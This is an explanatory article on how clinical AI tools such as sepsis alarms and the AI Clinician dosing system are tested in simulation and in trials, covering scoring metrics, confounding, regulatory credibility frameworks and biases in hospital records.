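# Testing clinical AI tools in simulation before hospital use, and how far the results predict live trials

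## What it means to test a clinical AI tool in simulation

A clinical decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Some of these tools are older machine-learning models that turn a set of measurements into a risk score. Others are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which read notes and answer in prose. Before either kind is used in patient care, its developers usually test it on past patients' records, invented cases or computer-generated patients. Simulated evaluation means any test of this sort, in which the tool's output cannot affect a real patient.

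### A sepsis tool in two versions

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. It can progress to septic shock, in which fluid given through a drip no longer keeps blood pressure up and the patient needs vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

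Some hospital software monitors electronic records and warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. Sepsis is hard to detect early because fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in many other illnesses (CIDRAP, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). Simple automated alerts, which compute a standard score from the patient's vital signs, are already widespread in hospitals in high-income countries (*Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*). Machine-learning versions are also on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared one from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026. It was the first AI system for continuous sepsis monitoring to be cleared, but many sepsis tools have run in hospitals without any FDA review (MedCity News, *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts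 & Saving Lives*, 2026).

The other version recommends how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give. A real example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it by reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns which actions tend to lead to the best results later on. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains how it works. The tool was trained on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of admissions to Boston teaching hospitals between 2001 and 2012. The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software assigns the patient to one of 750 states and uses that state to suggest doses of fluid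 and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor in septic shock.

Aldo Faisal, one of the developers, told IEEE Spectrum in *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* that the aim was to make the software "act like a doctor" and not merely see like one. Past patient records are much more useful for testing software that gives warnings than software that recommends doses. Testers can check a warning against what the patient turned out to have, but a recommended dose is meant to change what happens next, and the records show only what happened under the dose the doctors actually gave.

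### What is real in each kind of test

Researchers can test either version in roughly six ways. Papers use different names for them, so it is safer to distinguish them by which parts of the situation are real.

| Kind of test | Patient | Data | Clinician | Can the output affect a patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record replay | Real, but in the past | Stored record | None | No |
| Written case | Invented, or adapted from a record | Facts that the case-writer selects | None, or real ones answering questions | No |
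| Virtual patient | A computer model, or a language model in a role | Generated as the test runs | None, simulated or real | No |
| Simulated ward | Usually a mannequin | Prepared charts and monitor readings | Real | No |
| Silent trial | Real and in hospital now | Live record | Real, but cannot see the output | No |
| Live trial | Real and in hospital now | Live record | Real, and free to act on the output | Yes |

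In a record replay, researchers feed a stored admission to the tool as if it were happening live, so that at ten in the morning the tool has only the measurements that existed by ten. They note whether and when it would have raised an alarm, then score the alarms against a reference standard. This is whatever they have agreed to treat as the correct answer, such as a diagnosis code or the judgment of experts who read the chart. The first evaluation of the AI Clinician was of this general kind. It used patients kept out of the training data, but the developers had to score the tool indirectly because of the missing-dose problem.

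Written cases range from examination questions to long charts. Examination questions are the simplest, since the writer has already picked out the relevant facts and made sure there is one right answer. Bang notes in a systematic review of medical benchmarks that language models now routinely beat human scores on medical licensing examinations, but that their performance in practice remains poorly understood. Written cases can also involve real clinicians. The *Quantifying the impact* experiment used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescribing. Experts picked half of the scenarios to include both cases where its doses resembled those given by the doctors in MIMIC-III and cases where they did not.

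A virtual patient, unlike a written case, responds to what the tool does. If a dosing tool recommends more fluid, a computer model of the circulation calculates a new blood pressure, which the tool must then respond to. Other virtual patients are language models that answer questions about symptoms. Both kinds of response depend on a model of illness that may be wrong.

Simulated wards include clinicians in the test. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward, which had a mannequin, a bedside monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for six sepsis patients, before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made some of it deliberately dangerous. An experiment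 like this can show how doctors respond to bad advice, but not how often a real tool would give it.

A silent trial, also called shadow deployment, runs the tool on current patients in real time but hides its output from the staff treating them. As in a simulated test, the tool can neither help nor harm patients, although a silent trial is not strictly a simulation because it involves real patients during their treatment. Imperial College London has registered a silent trial of the AI Clinician, titled *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. Clinicians see the output and can act on it only in a live trial.

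### How researchers score a warning

Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, give a worked example that is easy to apply to sepsis. Of 1,000 people, 200 have the disease. The test flags 160 of them, along with 100 of the 800 healthy people. Its sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it does not flag, is 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. But a nurse looking at an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, which here is 160 of the 260 people flagged, or about 62%.

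On a ward where only 40 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same test, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, catches 32 of them and raises 120 false alarms among the other 960, so roughly one alarm in five is right. A developer who tests on a collection of cases rich in sepsis will therefore report a higher positive predictive value than the tool would have on an ordinary ward. Real figures can be worse. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that when outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning tool, they found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, meaning that it missed two cases in three and about seven in eight of its alarms were false.

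Most warning tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

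AUROC depends only on how a tool ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the risk scores are accurate. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. Halving every score in the example above would leave the AUROC at 0.83, but if the original risks were accurate, a doctor relying on the new ones would underestimate every patient's risk by half. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies of language models in health care, which found that only 1.2% assessed calibration.

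*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) points out that none of these measures captures what patients care about most, which is whether using the tool improves their care. Finding that out requires measuring what happens after the tool gives its answers. Process measures record what clinicians did, while patient outcomes record what happened to the patient, such as death or recovery. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives an example of a process measure from a Thai trial of a sepsis alert, in which the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. Faster antibiotics ought to save lives in sepsis, but that needs its own evidence.

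### Confounding and randomisation

Showing that a tool changed an outcome requires a comparison, which can easily mislead. James Leo, a chief medical officer at the health system MemorialCare, told MedCity News that mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when staff engage with Bayesian Health's alarm. The figure appears to compare patients whose alarms staff answered with patients whose alarms they did not. Those groups may have differed from the start, so the alarm may not explain the lower mortality.

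Suppose, for example, that an alarm has no effect. On a quiet ward, 10% of the flagged patients die, and staff answer 80 of 100 alarms promptly. On an overstretched ward, 20% die, and staff answer 20 of 100 promptly. Across both wards, 12 of the 100 patients whose alarms got a prompt answer die (eight from the quiet ward and four from the overstretched one), compared with 18 of the other 100. The alarm seems to prevent six deaths per hundred patients, but the gap is due entirely to the difference between the wards. This is called confounding, which happens when something else influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Statisticians can adjust for confounders that the hospital recorded, but can do little about any others.

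The problem is worse for tools that recommend doses. Sicker patients get more vasopressor and die more often, so the drug can appear harmful in the raw record. Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the AI Clinician would have chosen. One would expect this if the doses were good, but it could also happen if those patients were easier to treat.

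Randomisation deals with confounding by letting chance decide who gets the tool. Any other differences between the groups, including in things nobody measured, are then due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups grow. Trials can randomise clinicians instead of patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without a language model in the medical record and followed 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failures did not differ significantly between the groups. Randomising clinicians makes sense here because a clinician who has read the model's advice about one patient would remember it when treating the next without the tool.

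### Where the evidence lies

A good result from a replay, a written case or a mock ward is a proof of concept. It is evidence that a tool could work and merits further testing, but not that it benefits patients. *Artificial intelligence in health care* calls the AI Clinician a proof of concept. Most published evidence about clinical AI is no stronger than this. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues found that the vast majority of studies of the older machine-learning tools were retrospective. They cited a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, only 6% of which had tested the software on data from outside the institutions that supplied its training data.

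In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help them find and sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share of all studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Examination-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
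| of which prospective randomised trials | 19 | 0.4% |

The 1,048 studies in the third row used real patient data, but this can mean running a model over stored notes, so the figure is not a count of live tests. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30. The models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was. An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues found real patient data in only 5% of studies, so the share may be rising, though the two teams may not have counted the same things.

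Randomised trials have become more common. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, searched up to 3 April 2026 and found 73 trials, which produced 74 reports: two from 2023, eight from 2024, 39 from 2025 and 25 from the first months of 2026. Their inclusion criteria were broader than those behind the figure of 19. They included chatbots that inform patients or offer mental health support, and trials without real patients, such as those that randomise doctors to answer written cases with or without a language model. Seventeen of the 74 reports used written or standardised cases. Only 14 of the 74 concerned clinical decision support, and ten of those used such cases, which leaves four reports of randomised decision support in real patient encounters.

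## Why a simulated result counts only as proof of concept

The usual view is that a simulated result justifies the next test of a tool but not its routine use. That view rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A simulated result holds only if the simulation's assumptions hold.
2. The data behind the simulation cannot confirm all of those assumptions.
3. Once staff start using the tool it changes what they do, and so changes the situation that the researchers simulated.
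4. If an assumption is false, patients bear the harm.

The version of the sepsis tool that recommends doses is a good case to try these on, because its output is a treatment.

### The assumptions behind a dose

When Komorowski and colleagues scored the AI Clinician on old records, their result rested on several assumptions. Patients whom the software assigned to the same state had to be alike in whatever affected both their treatment and their chance of survival. The recorded doses had to be the doses that patients got. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a record may show what a doctor ordered rather than what a nurse gave. The software also had to be rewarded for the right outcome. In another of Zhao's examples, software rewarded for short hospital stays may learn to send patients home too early.

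Virtual patients avoid some of these assumptions but need others about how the body works. Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, reviewed the computer models that engineers use to develop devices that treat critical-care patients automatically, including by giving fluid and blood-pressure drugs. In one study, researchers tested a fluid controller on 100 versions of a virtual patient with too little blood in circulation. The researchers acknowledged that the model left out urine. Fluid that a real patient would pass stayed in the virtual one, so the simulation could underestimate how much fluid the controller would give at a bedside. This error may be minor over an hour but grow large over a day.

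### What the records cannot settle

Some assumptions are easy to check. Testers can count how often doctors gave a particular dose to patients in a particular state. If they find only two cases, the advice has almost no data behind it. Zhao warns that this can happen even in a database of millions of records if both the dose and the kind of patient are rare.

Hidden differences between patients are much harder to deal with. Suppose 200 patients look the same in the record. Doctors gave 100 of them a high dose of vasopressor, and 40 died. They gave the other 100 a low dose, and 20 died. The patients may really have been alike, in which case the high dose killed 20 of them. Or doctors may have reserved the high dose for patients with mottled skin, a sign of failing circulation that nobody wrote down. If 60 of those patients would have died on the low dose, the high dose saved 20 lives.

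Both explanations produce the same records. Software that learns from them will recommend the low dose either way, and if the second explanation is true, following that recommendation will kill 20 of the sicker patients. Testing on patients kept out of the training data won't show which explanation is true, because the same doctors treated them the same way and their records will show the same pattern.

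Testers can at least work out how large the hidden difference would have to be for the high dose to help. It helps if more than 40 of the 100 patients who got it would have died on the low dose. An experienced doctor may have a view on whether that is plausible, but that view would not come from the records. To settle the question, someone would have to start recording the missing sign or assign doses at random.

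Engineers calibrate a virtual patient model by adjusting its parameters until its output matches some measurements. A good match is weak evidence that the model is right, because they chose the parameters to produce it. Validation means comparing the model with data not used to build it. Parvinian and colleagues found that it was often unclear whether engineers had validated their models or only calibrated them. One model of how an anaesthetic affects brain activity did not appear to follow a patient's data outside the stretches used to calibrate it.

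### How the tool changes the ward

Even a perfect model of the patients in the AI Clinician's training data would describe wards where doctors chose the doses. Suppose the tool recommends less fluid and earlier vasopressor than those doctors gave. A ward that follows it will soon have patients who have received little fluid and a lot of vasopressor. If that combination is rare in the training data, the tool's next dose recommendation for those patients will be based on very few examples.

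Zhao distinguishes this from the more familiar worry about whether a model stays accurate in a new population. A dosing tool also has to stay accurate on patients its own advice has affected. The tool has most to offer where it disagrees with doctors, but the records contain the least evidence for its advice in those cases.

Doctors will also change, delay or ignore some recommendations, so the care patients receive depends on both doctor and software, and no replay has tested the two together. Accurate software does not necessarily improve that care. Vasey (2023), in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies, all older than today's language models, and found no robust evidence that clinicians diagnosed better with AI support.

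Researchers can simulate the ward as well as the patient. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lam, 2026) reviewed computer models of the whole path through care, which can include how many staff and beds are available and how often clinicians follow the tool's advice. A tool that correctly identifies patients for intensive care will not help them if the unit is full, and such a model can reveal this problem before a hospital pays for a pilot. Fewer than 3% of at least 886 studies of decision support tools had used this kind of model.

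Simulating more of the hospital makes the test more realistic, but it also adds assumptions. For example, the designers have to decide how often the simulated doctors follow the tool's advice. If they choose 80%, but real doctors follow it only when they would have given the same dose anyway, the benefit in the simulation will not appear on the ward.

### Who bears the cost of an error

Researchers often act on untested assumptions. When they use a model to choose their next experiment, a wrong prediction wastes time and money, as Parvinian and colleagues note. On a sepsis ward, a wrong prediction can harm the patient. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off blood to the fingers or bowel. A doctor with the final say will probably catch an absurd dose, but a dose that is slightly wrong for many patients will look reasonable each time. Average results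 can also hide harm to a smaller group.

Zhao argues that a tool needs stronger evidence the more immediate and harder to reverse its actions are. By that standard, a dosing tool needs stronger evidence than a sepsis alarm, since one false alarm mostly wastes staff time.

A simulated result may still be correct, but acting on it is a gamble, and the stakes depend on the action. Using a replay to choose the next test puts some research money at risk, while using it to decide how to treat every septic patient puts lives at risk. The argument also depends on there being a safer way to check the result. For hospital software there nearly always is, because staff can run the tool silently and then try it on a small number of closely watched patients. If no such step were possible, the case for acting on a simulation would be stronger.

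An unimpressive result can still be a proof of concept. Vasey also built software that suggested prescriptions for patients with complications after surgery, and tested it on held-out records. Its top ten suggestions included no more of the drugs doctors later prescribed than a list of the most common prescriptions did. It did 12% better than the list on a measure that accounted for how common each drug was. Vasey called this a proof of concept and wrote that the software needed more development and evaluation before anyone could claim it was clinically useful.

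### Why regulators accept some simulations

One objection to treating simulated results only as proof of concept is that regulators already rely on simulations. FDA scientists routinely review simulation results that companies submit, and the agency has accepted a simulator of diabetes patients in place of animal tests. If simulation is acceptable for insulin, it is not obvious why a sepsis tool should always need further testing.

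A simulated result counts only as proof of concept because of how engineers decide whether a simulation is good enough. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for the verification and validation of medical device models. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that they are the right equations by comparing the output with the real world. The committee's slides, ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, explain that the standard is meant to help determine how much checking a model needs, since other documents already cover how to do it. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on the standard. Companies had often sent the agency simulation results without a clear rationale for trusting the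 model.

The process begins with the question of interest, the specific decision or concern the model will help address. Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance for the FDA, said this question should be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Does the metal implant resist fracture under the worst expected load?" is about right.

The next step is to define the context of use, which states what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will be used with it. Model risk then depends on two judgments. Model influence is how far the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, such as laboratory, animal or clinical data. Decision consequence is the likelihood and severity of harm, usually to the patient, if the decision is wrong. Higher model risk requires more rigorous checking.

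These are the first three of nine steps in the FDA's framework. In the next three, developers choose what evidence to collect, set a target for the rigour of each part, and explain why the plan would be sufficient. For the number of samples in a laboratory test, the levels of rigour range from a single sample to a statistically relevant number. The FDA recommends that developers bring it the plan at this point. They then carry out the plan, judge whether the evidence they obtained is adequate, and write a report. If they can't achieve the plan, ASME advises them to consider redefining the context of use, which in practice can mean relying less on the model.

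V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will validate a model against well-controlled laboratory tests. Engineers can test an implant this way, but not a patient with septic shock. The FDA's version therefore also allows other comparisons, such as comparing the model with animal or clinical data, or a population of virtual patients with a real one.

The guidance covers models based on physical or physiological principles, such as equations for blood flow, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. It could therefore apply to a virtual patient used to test the dosing tool, but not to the dosing rules the tool learned from records or to a language model playing a patient. Its recommendations are not binding. The Digital Medicine Society summarises a similar seven-step framework for AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs.

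Engineers have not always tested virtual patients more thoroughly for riskier uses. In their 2019 review, Parvinian and colleagues found no clear link between how engineers used a virtual patient and how thoroughly they had tested it.

### One simulation, different questions

The standard applies to a particular use of a model, so a simulation that is sufficient for one question can be inadequate for another. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, considered two uses of a computer model of the metal plates that surgeons fix to broken ribs. In one, the manufacturer adds screw holes to a plate and relies on the model alone to show that it performs as well as before. In the other, the manufacturer introduces plates with a new curve and also tests them physically. A wrong decision would do moderate harm in both cases. But the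 model's influence is high when it is the only evidence and medium when there are physical tests, so the change to the screw holes calls for stricter checking of the model.

The model's results were within 5% of those from bending tests, and it predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. Nobody had bent a plate with the extra holes, and Park and Lee accept that an experiment would usefully confirm the prediction. Because the predicted difference is much smaller than the model's error, it is reassuring only if that error is nearly the same for both designs.

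*A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* describes a model that predicts how patients will respond to different doses of new tuberculosis treatments. The researchers rate the model's influence on the choice of dose as low, because that choice will be based mainly on clinical studies. They can tolerate more uncertainty in the simulation because trials in patients come afterwards.

One could rate three questions about the sepsis dosing tool the same way. Suppose the simulation is a virtual patient with a fairly simple model of the circulation.

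| Question | Other evidence | Influence of the simulation | Consequence of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two versions should go into the next test? | The next test | Low | Wasted time |
| Does the software respond safely when the blood-pressure signal fails? | Laboratory tests of the equipment | Medium | Possible serious harm |
| Can staff follow its doses for every patient with septic shock? | None | High | Deaths |

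The virtual patient may well be good enough for choosing between versions of the tool. It may also be good enough for testing the response to a signal failure, if the simulated faults are realistic. Parvinian and colleagues note that a simple model of the body may be sufficient for testing a controller against disturbances. To support use in every patient with septic shock, the model would have to behave like the whole range of real patients, and the developers would need strong evidence that it did. The FDA can consistently accept the model for choosing between versions and reject it as support for use in every patient with septic shock.

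According to *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, when developers want a simulated trial to influence a human one, the context of use should generally describe how the simulation will refine, reduce or replace the use of human subjects. The model has far more influence if it replaces human subjects than if it helps refine a trial's design.

### Trials have weaknesses too

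Trials can also fail to generalise. The Kenyan trial of a language model took place in primary care, and its result may not apply to an intensive-care unit in Boston. Zhao notes that a treatment rule validated in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or record-keeping, so a hospital should check a tool locally even after a good trial elsewhere.

Results from simulations and randomised trials both have to carry over to new hospitals, but a simulated result may be wrong even about the patients it describes. It relies on doctors having recorded every reason for the doses they chose, and it assumes what staff will do with the tool's advice. A randomised trial doesn't need those records to be complete, and it measures how staff use the advice.

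Speed is a harder problem. Lam describes trials as expensive and poorly suited to tools that developers often update or retrain, and by the time researchers publish a trial of one language model, hospitals may be using its successor. The trial will still have measured things that change more slowly than the model, such as whether staff read the advice. Developers can then use simulation to check the update, by running the old and new versions on the same records and examining the cases where they disagree. How the update changes the tool's output is a narrower question than whether the tool works, and the trial provides part of the answer. The records used in the simulation also go out of date.

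Some low-risk tools can also be tested with faster designs. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers repeatedly randomise whether each person gets, say, a phone reminder. Zhao warns that such rapid randomisation would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

Finally, if the tool works, delaying it leads to avoidable deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

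A hypothetical example shows what this objection depends on. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 10,000 patients with septic shock a year, and the dosing tool either prevents or causes four deaths per hundred patients, or 400 a year if every patient gets it. The hospitals can adopt the tool at once, or they can first run a year-long trial in which half the patients get it, and keep it only if it works.

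If there is a 50% chance that the tool works, adopting it at once saves no lives on average. The trial also saves none in its first year, but after that it saves an average of 200 lives a year, because the hospitals drop the tool if it is harmful. If the chance is 90%, adopting the tool at once saves an average of 320 lives a year. The trial saves 160 in its first year and 360 a year from then on, so its total takes five years to catch up. Hospitals that expected to replace the tool after three years would therefore save more lives on average by skipping the trial.

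The objection is sound if people have good reason to be very confident in the tool. Replaying old records cannot justify that confidence for a dosing tool, because doctors may have chosen doses for reasons the records don't include. The calculation also assumes that, without a trial, nobody would notice if the tool were harmful. Monitoring might reveal the harm, though confounding would make the tool's effect hard to isolate.

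### Zhao's evidence ladder

Zhao's September 2026 paper arranges the evidence for tools like the AI Clinician on a six-rung ladder. The examples in the right-hand column apply the ladder to the sepsis dosing tool.

| Rung | Question | Example for the dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem, as the developers set it up, match clinical reality? | Doctors agree that four-hour blocks and the chosen outcome make sense |
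| Identification | Can old data support the comparison? | Testers check how often doctors gave the recommended doses, and why |
| Estimation | Does the tool appear to improve outcomes? | Testers estimate survival by several methods and compare the tool with usual care and simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Testers vary the hidden differences between patients and look at smaller groups |
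| Prospective study | Does the tool help in actual use? | Staff run the tool silently, then in a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | The hospital tracks doses, deaths and rejected advice, and can withdraw the tool |

Later stages of evaluation depend on the earlier ones and do not replace them. If the developers chose the wrong outcome at the start, even a flawless trial will test a tool designed for the wrong goal.

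Zhao calls retrospective performance "an early result, not a failed version of a clinical trial". Work on old records can identify promising patterns of treatment, rule out a tool whose advice has too little data behind it, and let developers compare ways of setting up the problem before any patient is involved. Zhao objects to describing a high estimated score as a clinical improvement, and proposes that every study carry an "evidence card" stating the highest level of evidence it has reached, its assumptions, and the conditions under which the tool would become unacceptable.

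The ladder is more useful for sorting evidence than for predicting success. Zhao's paper is a narrative review and gives no figures for how often tools that do well on the lower rungs succeed on the higher ones. The fifth rung covers both silent and controlled trials, so a card that gave only the rung would not show whether anyone had acted on the tool's advice. Zhao's proposed card avoids this by listing silent deployment and randomised evaluation separately.

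## What hospital records get wrong, and how that distorts a simulated test

Hospital staff write records to treat patients and bill for their care, not to evaluate AI tools. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the records therefore reflect patients' dealings with the hospital as well as their health. The date beside a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. A high white-cell count appears only if someone ordered the test.

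Researchers who replay old records use them both as the tool's input and as the reference standard for its output. Faults in the reference standard alone usually make a good tool look worse than it is, but faults that affect both the input and the reference standard tend to make a tool look better than it is. The second kind is more dangerous because researchers have little reason to look for a mistake behind a good score.

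### Wrong and missing diagnoses

No single test can show for certain whether a patient has sepsis. To find the cases among thousands of admissions, researchers use billing codes or a rule that a computer can apply, such as one requiring a blood culture, antibiotics and a failing organ within a few days of each other. Either method will miss some real cases and include some patients who never had sepsis, and these errors are called label noise.

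Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for it. The records lack a diagnosis for 30% of the patients with the disease and wrongly list one for 5% of those without it.

| | Recorded as having the disease | Recorded as not having it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the disease | 70, of whom the tool flags 63 | 30, of whom it flags 27 |
| 900 patients without it | 45, of whom it flags 4.5 | 855, of whom it flags 85.5 |
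| Total | 115, of whom it flags 67.5 | 885, of whom it flags 112.5 |

Measured against this record, the tool appears to have a sensitivity of about 59% (67.5 of 115 patients) and a specificity of about 87% (772.5 of 885). The counts include half-patients because they are averages. Half of the tool's alarms are correct, but only 37.5% appear to be.

Apparent sensitivity falls most because the disease is rare. The 45 healthy patients with a wrong diagnosis make up 39% of the recorded cases, and the tool correctly classes nearly all of them as healthy. If the record had missed the same 30 cases but contained no false diagnoses, apparent sensitivity would have stayed at 90%.

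All this assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that the tool is just as likely to flag a sick patient whose diagnosis is missing from the records as one whose diagnosis is recorded. Training the tool on the same faulty labels can break that assumption. For example, the hospital's doctors might tend to miss the disease in elderly patients without a fever, and to diagnose it when it is absent in patients who have a fever after surgery. A tool trained on their records can learn to make the same mistakes.

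Suppose a tool trained to imitate recorded diagnoses flags 90% of patients who have one and 10% of those who don't, whether or not they have the disease. Measured against the records, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. But it flags only 66 of the 100 patients with the disease (63 of the 70 with a recorded diagnosis and three of the 30 without), so its true sensitivity is 66%. It also flags 126 of the 900 healthy patients, so its true specificity is 86%.

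A developer who compared the two tools on these records would pick the imitating tool, although the other is better on both measures. As with the dosing tool, testing on held-out records would not reveal the mistake.

Software cannot learn errors that follow no pattern, and some real label noise seems fairly harmless in training. In *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025) compared a Dublin maternity hospital's main record of gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy, with the diabetes team's up-to-date list of laboratory-confirmed cases. Of 3,952 confirmed cases, 564 (14.3%) had no diagnosis in the main record. Another 771 women had a diagnosis there but were not on the team's list.

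The researchers then trained models to predict the disease from information collected early in pregnancy. Average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds, was 0.451 after training on the faulty labels and 0.450 after training on checked ones. Testing against the faulty labels, however, lowered average precision from 0.450 to 0.395. AUROC barely moved, from 0.817 to 0.814, so reporting only AUROC would have hidden the problem. When the researchers added artificial errors to the test labels, wrongly added diagnoses did more damage than missing ones, as in the example above.

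However, the checked labels covered fewer patients than the original data, because Germaine and colleagues dropped every patient on whom the two sources disagreed. Those patients may have been unusually hard to classify, in which case removing them would by itself have raised the score.

### Tests that reveal a doctor's worry

Doctors order many tests because something about the patient worries them, so the order itself carries information, whatever the result. To measure how much, Agniel and colleagues used the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year, and examined how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

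Among patients whose white-cell count was normal when tested at 4 am, 85.4% survived for three years. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when the result was abnormal, with 93.0% surviving if the count was low and 91.4% if it was high. This is probably because doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 am for a patient who seems well.

The researchers also compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind) predicted three-year survival. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was more accurate than the result for 118 of these tests (68%). A sepsis alarm can pick up the same kind of signal, but the 68% is a poor guide to how much it depends on timing, because the models were deliberately simple and predicted three-year survival rather than sepsis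 in the next few hours.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. The models used demographic details, information available at admission and first-day charges, which largely reflect clinicians' decisions. They reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, close to that of published models that used the full medical record, so a tool can apparently score well by relying on what clinicians have already decided.

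Label leakage, in which a tool's input contains information that comes from the answer it is supposed to predict, can make a useless alarm look early in a sepsis replay. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal definition at 1 pm. A tool that reads the orders raises its alarm at 12:10. The replay counts this as 50 minutes' warning, but on the ward the doctor would already have acted before the alarm sounded.

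Selective testing affects the reference standard too. If nobody suspects that a patient has sepsis, nobody takes a culture, and the patient may go home undiagnosed. A replay would then count a correct alert for that patient as a false alarm. Tools therefore score better in replays when they agree with the doctors and worse when they catch cases the doctors missed, even though catching those cases is the main reason for having an alarm.

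Leakage is most direct when the tool's inputs are the measurements that define the label it must predict. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, describes software that receives the answers to a questionnaire whose score determines the label, so the software only reconstructs the scoring rule. A sepsis tool comes close to this if it reads the same laboratory results that researchers use to decide when sepsis began.

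Missing tests are another problem. Many models need a number for every input, so developers have to fill in, or impute, the missing values. Doctors seldom measure lactate, a marker of poor circulation, in patients who look well, so a developer who fills in a normal value will usually be right and the tool's score will barely drop. But that value can be wrong for a patient who is getting sicker without anyone noticing. The tool then gives no alert, and if the diagnosis is also missing from the record, the replay counts the lack of an alert as correct.

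Some imputation methods also use future measurements. If lactate was 2 at 8 am and 6 at 4 pm, drawing a straight line between them gives 4 at noon. A live tool at noon would have had only the 2, so the replay makes the tool look quicker than it is. Imputation also may not hide which tests doctors ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to fill the gaps, and acknowledges that its prediction model could still partly detect the pattern of testing.

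Uneven testing can create a false biological finding. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

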